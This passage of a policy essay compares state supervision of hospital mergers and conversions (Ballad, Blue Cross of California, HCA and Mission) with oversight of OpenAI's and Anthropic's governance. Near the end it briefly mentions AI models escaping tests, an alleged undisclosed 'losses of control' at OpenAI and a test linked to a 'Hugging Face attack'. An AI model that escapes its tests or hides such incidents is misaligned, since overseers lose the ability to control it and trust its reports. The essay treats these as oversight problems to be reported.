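Ballad has largely kept the promises that are easy to measure. According to the COPA Monitor's *Certificate Of Public Advantage Monitor Annual Report* (2026), it met its price limits in the year to June 2025 and provided $65.8 million in charity care against a target of $45.5 million. It was about $4.1 million behind on mental health spending. The state actively supervised the deal, refusing to count another $917,720 that Ballad had asked to add after the year ended.

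The results for patients are mixed. Ten of Ballad's 18 main quality measures had improved since 2017 and seven had worsened. The rate of pressure ulcers fell from 1.07 to 0.18, but the share of patients who would recommend the hospital fell from 73.7% to 60.5%, according to the Tennessee Department of Health's *Certificate of Public Advantage Department Annual Report* (2026). The pandemic hurt hospitals everywhere, though the monitor cited evidence that most had recovered. A hospital that can't raise its prices can still save money by letting quality decline, which is much harder for a state to limit.

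Some of the improvements might have happened without the merger. Smoking among pregnant women in the Tennessee counties that Ballad serves fell by about 65% between 2014 and 2024, but it fell by the same proportion in comparable counties. Preventable hospital stays among adults fell from 25.6 per 1,000 people in 2017 to 20.0 in 2024, but the state didn't compare that drop with the change in similar counties.

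The state has also kept changing the terms. It had amended them three times by July 2022 and suspended several during the pandemic. FTC staff reported concern that Ballad had regained the ability to oppose competitors' applications to open new facilities. A fifth revised version took effect in January 2025 and made the test more demanding by raising the weight of quality in Ballad's yearly score from 20% to 40%. However, the state calculated no score for the transition year and still concluded that the merger benefits the public.

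Tennessee would also find it hard to decide against Ballad, because withdrawing the certificate without splitting up the hospitals could leave patients with an unregulated monopoly, as happened in Asheville after 2016. Ballad's managers presumably know this, which weakens the threat of withdrawal. OpenAI's supervisors have a similar problem, because investors have already put in money on the new terms.

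### Blue Cross of California

Conversions raise the separate question of who gets the charity's wealth. In 1993 Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary called WellPoint and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public. Blue Cross argued that it owed nothing to charity because the parent was still a nonprofit. State officials came to disagree, under pressure from consumer groups and legislators. A 1996 deal put more than $3 billion into two new foundations, the California HealthCare Foundation and the California Endowment.

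The foundations were separate from the insurer and sold their WellPoint shares over time instead of trying to run the company. The deal preserved the money for charitable use but gave the foundations no lasting say over how WellPoint treated its customers.

OpenAI's charity kept both its shares and its control. In its September 2025 *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Public Citizen asked for something closer to the Blue Cross model. It wanted the attorneys general to dissolve the charity and give its assets, including its control of the company, to independent charities. Failing that, it wanted the payment for ending the profit caps to go to an independent charity, because it believed the OpenAI charity's grants would otherwise serve the company's interests. The second option would have protected the grants from the company's influence but left safety decisions under the control of a board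 that Public Citizen distrusted.

### HCA's purchase of Mission

In 2019 Mission's board sold the hospital system to HCA, the largest for-profit hospital chain, for $1.5 billion. According to Hall, the board had failed to win higher payments from its main insurer in 2017 and feared that Mission couldn't keep up its services alone. The board also liked the idea of using the money to create a foundation, the Dogwood Health Trust, to improve health in the region.

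Josh Stein, then North Carolina's attorney general, had "limited authority" over such sales, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Stein Works for Quality Health Care*. He still obtained an independent monitor and a promise to maintain services for ten years. HCA and Mission agreed that he could enforce the contract, according to Asheville Watchdog's *HCA lawyers blast AG’s investigative demand as legally improper*.

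In October 2023 the monitor, a consulting firm hired by Dogwood, reported no compliance problems. Two months later Stein sued HCA over emergency and cancer care. HCA cited the monitor's finding in its defence, according to Asheville Watchdog's *Attorney General sues HCA and Mission alleging violations of purchase agreement*. Also in December, state inspectors found patients at Mission in "immediate jeopardy", the most serious failing a US hospital can be cited for. Federal regulators have now made that finding there four times in five years.

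HCA promised that it "shall not discontinue" certain services, and the dispute is over whether cutting staff or quality breaks that promise. For example, an emergency room might stay open with half its nurses. HCA argued that the contract was "silent as to the quantity or quality of services required" (Jones, *HCA, Responding to Stein Lawsuit, Says it Never Committed to Quality Care*). In July 2026 a judge found both sides' readings reasonable and sent the case to trial (Kokai, *Retiring judge allows Jackson's Asheville hospital lawsuit to proceed*, 2026). By October HCA was disputing the state's authority to enforce the contract at all (North Carolina Health News, *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state's authority*, 2026). OpenAI's agreement with California could lead to a similar argument, because it doesn't define "safety and security".

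Hall also credits HCA with completing building projects, helping Mission in Asheville cope with COVID-19, and paying local taxes that a nonprofit wouldn't owe. But Mission's prices are still high. Whoriskey (2026), in *Same Knee Surgery, Twice the Price*, found that a knee replacement cost about $40,000 at Mission and $16,000 at a hospital little more than an hour away, under the same health plan. This compares only one operation at two hospitals, and Mission's earlier years as an unsupervised nonprofit monopoly may explain much of the gap. A judge also refused to let a private antitrust suit proceed as a class action, according to North Carolina Health News' *Antitrust lawsuit against Mission, HCA hits roadblock* (2026).

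### Design lessons for AI developers

The table compares OpenAI and Anthropic on six features of a supervised deal. It also marks whether the case for each feature rests on evidence from these health care deals or only on analogy.

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate boards | No; most of the charity's directors sit on both | Yes; the trustees are not company directors | Analogy |
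| Staff who answer to the overseer | Very few | Trustees rely largely on the company for information | Some evidence |
| Costs paid by the supervised body | Only for reviews of certain transactions | No official supervises its mission | Some evidence |
| Public reports | At least yearly, with loose requirements | Delaware requires a report to shareholders, not the public | Some evidence |
| No expiry date | Neither side can end the agreement alone, but the charity can give up its control | The Trust's share doesn't expire, but shareholders can change the Trust | Strongest evidence |
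| Laws that apply whatever the legal form | Yes | Yes | Some evidence |

None of the hospital studies compares overlapping boards with separate ones. North Carolina dictated who could sit on Mission's board, and prices still rose, so rules about membership aren't enough to prevent price increases. The argument for separating OpenAI's boards rests only on general reasoning, which also supports the opposite view. A director on both boards has conflicting duties, but one who sits only on the charity's board knows less about the company.

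Ballad's monitor relied heavily on the company he was monitoring. Ballad's own auditors examined its promised spending, and he reviewed their work. He invited patients to three meetings, and nobody came. He then surveyed about 300 patients and got roughly 40 replies. Of those, 36 said they would recommend Ballad, a much higher share than in the state's figures, though the questions may have differed. In Asheville, a monitor checking the contract reported no problem, but inspectors who later examined patient care found dangers. The monitor and the inspectors were checking different things, so the case is better evidence for examining conduct directly than for any particular staffing arrangement. OpenAI's charity, which has few staff, would need its own people who could examine a test environment.

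**Costs paid by the supervised body.** Public budgets are an unreliable way to pay for long supervision. Soon after West Virginia approved a hospital merger in 2016, its legislature halved the funding of the agency supervising it and removed the board that had approved it. Horwitz told Axios that the organisation should pay because it "has all the money". She also doubted that a charity could keep control of a company just by appointing directors. But the organisation that pays for a monitor shouldn't choose it. Dogwood, which hired Mission's monitor, existed because of the sale. An attorney general could instead hire the experts and send OpenAI the bill. Twenty specialists at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, or 1% of what the OpenAI Foundation planned to spend on grants and other work in a year.

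**Public reports.** Tennessee's reports let anyone see that patients have become less willing to recommend Ballad, even though the state's overall verdict is favourable. But state law keeps complaints about the merger confidential, and there is little evidence that publishing the reports made Ballad improve. A useful report on OpenAI would include figures that could embarrass it, such as how many models the safety committee delayed and how often a model escaped a test. California alleges that OpenAI did not disclose most of its losses of control.

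It would make more sense to end supervision of a merger when competition returns than on a fixed date. This lesson has the best support, because prices jumped at Mission, Benefis and Southern Maine once supervision ended. States still agree to time limits, even though the mergers themselves have no end date. *Sanford-North Memorial deal closes after systems ink oversight agreement* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that the two hospital systems accepted ten years of state oversight when they combined in Minnesota in September 2026.

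The price results apply only partly to AI. OpenAI has strong competitors, which should restrain its prices as Palmetto's competitors may have restrained Palmetto's, but competition doesn't restrain dangerous testing and may encourage it. Supervision of Mission and Benefis ended because the hospitals lobbied to end it. OpenAI's charity could likewise agree to give up its special shares, and California couldn't veto the decision.

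Some laws apply whatever an organization's legal form. Federal inspectors kept their power over Mission when it changed from nonprofit to for-profit, but North Carolina's special supervision had ended before the sale. The knee replacement comparison was possible because federal rules have required hospitals to disclose their prices since 2021, whoever owns them. California's SB 53 would likewise still bind OpenAI if its charity gave up control, and it binds Anthropic, which has no charity.

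General laws can also leave gaps. MaineHealth raised prices at the hospital the state hadn't restrained, and a developer could similarly do its riskiest work where the rules are weakest. For example, OpenAI's SB 53 framework largely leaves out internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. Enforcement matters too. After four findings of immediate jeopardy at Mission, Livingston (2026) asked in *The murky future of Mission* whether a fifth would make any difference.
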